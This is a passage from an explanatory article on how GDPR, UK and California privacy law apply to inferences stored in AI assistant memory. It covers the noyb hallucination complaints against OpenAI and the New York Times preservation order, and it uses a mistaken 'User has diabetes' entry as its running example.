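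A probability is harder to call wrong. Suppose the assistant records a 70% chance that the user has diabetes. The fact that the user doesn't have it doesn't refute the estimate, since 30% of people with such an estimate should turn out not to. But once the user denies having diabetes, the estimate should change. If people with diabetes would deny it 2% of the time, and people without it always would, the new probability is

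(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 4.5%

The numbers are invented, but a provider that kept using 70% after the denial would have trouble defending it as accurate for the purpose of personalising answers.

UK law defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", a definition quoted in the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*. A memory entry that presents a guess as fact could well be misleading in this sense. An entry such as "User is hard to please" is harder to challenge, because it is unclear what fact would disprove it.

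### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) proposed a new right to deal with such conclusions. They pointed to platforms that may be able to infer sexual orientation or an imminent suicide attempt from people's behaviour. People often cannot predict or check such inferences, and legal scholars dispute their status. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers call for changes to data protection law*, Mittelstadt argued that these methods weaken the connection between how people behave and how others see them.

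Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, a company would have to justify a high-risk inference before using it, explaining why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. A company would struggle to show that "User has diabetes" is a reliable inference from a question about storing insulin, since carers ask that too. The user could object on that ground without having to prove anything about their health.

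One objection to a duty to justify inferences in advance is that existing law already covers much of what it would require. The Nowak judgment brings opinions within data protection law, and the GDPR has strict rules for health data. The ICO also expects organisations whose AI agents might infer such data to have a legal basis for doing so and to make people aware that it could happen. The duty would also be hard to apply to an assistant that draws thousands of inferences from ordinary conversation, though limiting it to high-risk inferences would help.

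The new right would add little to rectification for the diabetes entry, because that entry is plainly false. It would add more for an entry recording that a user is bad with money, because the user may be unable to disprove it even if the provider cannot support it.

### California's rules

California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them "to create a profile about a consumer", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022). The profile an assistant synthesizes about its user closely fits that description.

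On March 10, 2022, California's attorney general confirmed that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business generates about them internally (Bonta and Lee, *Opinion No. 20-303*, 2022). According to Reed Smith's *CCPA's "right to know" includes inferences drawn from personal information*, this right applies whether the underlying information came from the consumer or another source. Businesses don't have to reveal trade secrets, but a business that withholds an inference on those grounds must prove that the exemption applies (IAPP, *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences*, 2022).

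Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information. Their right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the consumer, so a provider could argue that it has to delete the chat about insulin on request but not the conclusion it drew from that chat. The right to correct mostly makes up for this when the inference is false, but it doesn't help a user who wants a true inference deleted.

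### False answers and false entries

The best-known complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy concern false answers about people rather than its memory of its users. In April 2024, noyb complained on behalf of an unnamed public figure, later revealed to be its founder, Max Schrems. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI replied that it couldn't, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). OpenAI said it could block certain answers, but only by filtering all information about him (heise's *ChatGPT*).

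A second complaint followed in March 2025, after a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the right number and gender of his children, as the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports. In the complaint, noyb (2025) acknowledges that a newer model with web search may be less likely to repeat the claim. The complaint also says that OpenAI sent Holmen a template answer and warns users that its output may be inaccurate. noyb reads that warning as an admission that OpenAI can't comply with Article 5. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision.

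OpenAI had no entry to correct in either case, because the model generated the false claims from its weights, where no single record holds a fact such as Schrems's birthday. By contrast, the saved memory "User has diabetes" is a line of text in an account. The provider can find and change it without affecting anything else about the user, so it can't refuse the correction as technically impossible. A general warning that answers may be wrong is also a weak excuse for keeping an entry after the user has reported the mistake.

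Correcting a synthesized profile is less straightforward because a false claim may return after the provider edits the text. A guess in a model's activations disappears before anyone could answer a request about it.

Chats used for training raise the same problem as the noyb complaints. When the ICO consulted on generative AI, developers told it that retraining a model to remove someone's data would be impractical and recommended output filters instead. The ICO answered that filters may not be enough, because they don't remove the data from the model. It expects organisations to be able to act on requests about a trained model that contains personal data, but the industry gave it no clear evidence of a practical way to do this. It warned that companies without effective tools for this might be processing data unlawfully.

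In January 2026, the ICO came closer to addressing assistant memory in a report on AI agents. People it consulted noted that a false claim in an agent's memory could affect many later decisions. The ICO wrote that the remedy could range from resetting preferences to changing the model, depending on where the system stores the claim. It also found that a system's design affects how people can use their rights. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* explains that data is harder to find and correct when it moves between several agents. The ICO's report sets out early thinking, not formal guidance, so it doesn't specify what providers must do when a corrected claim returns.

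### The court order that stopped deletion

A court can also prevent a deletion that both the user and the provider want. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all of the logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without a court order, as Wang (2025) noted in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

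On May 13, 2025, she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order covered logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete and logs that privacy laws might require it to delete.

The order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and to most developers using OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt. A few days later, the court refused to reconsider because it was too early to judge whether the order was proportionate (Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). In June, district judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, according to Belanger's *NYT to start searching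 deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (2025).

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also has to keep saving logs from accounts linked to listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users are.

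Later that October, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could access this data, and OpenAI had not given it to the newspapers or the court. The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted late that month were still awaiting permanent deletion when the order came.

The dispute over chats has continued:

- In January 2026, Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). The news organisations were also asking for deleted chats, according to Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.
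- In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).
- In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of destroying millions of chat histories. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Crane-Newman, in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*).

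Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that the two sides were still arguing in September 2026 over whether the training was fair use.

The order should not have made deleted facts appear in ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI could use the separated copies only to meet its legal obligations. But a user who deleted a chat about an illness in June 2025 could not get OpenAI to erase it within the usual 30 days. For Europeans, the order also conflicted with the GDPR's general approach. The GDPR lets a company keep data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or national law, so OpenAI would have needed a different exception, such as the one for legal claims.

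### What the user with the diabetes entry could demand

The table applies the GDPR to the diabetes example. The answers are ones a provider could plausibly give, not quotations.

| Demand | Basis | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Show me what you have recorded or inferred about my health | Article 15 | Here are the entry and the profile text; we have no log of the chats behind them |
| Correct the entry and the profile sentence | Article 16 | Done, or: please send evidence |
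| Delete the two chats | Article 17 | Done within 30 days, unless a court orders us to keep them |
| Don't draw the same conclusion again | Article 5 | We will take reasonable steps but can't guarantee it |
| Remove the claim from any model trained on my chats | Articles 16 and 17 | We can filter answers; we can't find the claim in the weights |

The provider would find it hard to justify asking the user for evidence. Few people have a document showing that they don't have diabetes, and the provider's only grounds for saying this user has it are two questions the user asked. The user's explanation should outweigh those questions.

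The fourth demand determines whether the correction lasts. Article 5 requires a provider to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. A provider that knows its background process rereads old chats could reasonably be expected to keep a note that the user has rejected this claim. If the claim came back a month later because there was no such note, the provider would struggle to show that it had taken every reasonable step. No regulator or court has tested this argument in any of the cases described here.

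The user may also have a simpler argument that doesn't depend on whether the inference is true. The GDPR requires a special justification, such as explicit consent, for processing health data. If the provider had none when it inferred the diabetes, it should not have stored the entry, and the user could demand its erasure. This problem is less likely with Claude, which has an opt-in for health details.

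Correcting the entry to "User's father has diabetes" would record health data about the father, who may never have used the assistant. In the Nowak judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that one piece of information can be personal data about several people, so the father could also ask the provider to erase the entry. Wording such as "User does not have diabetes; the questions were for someone else" would correct the mistake while recording less about him.
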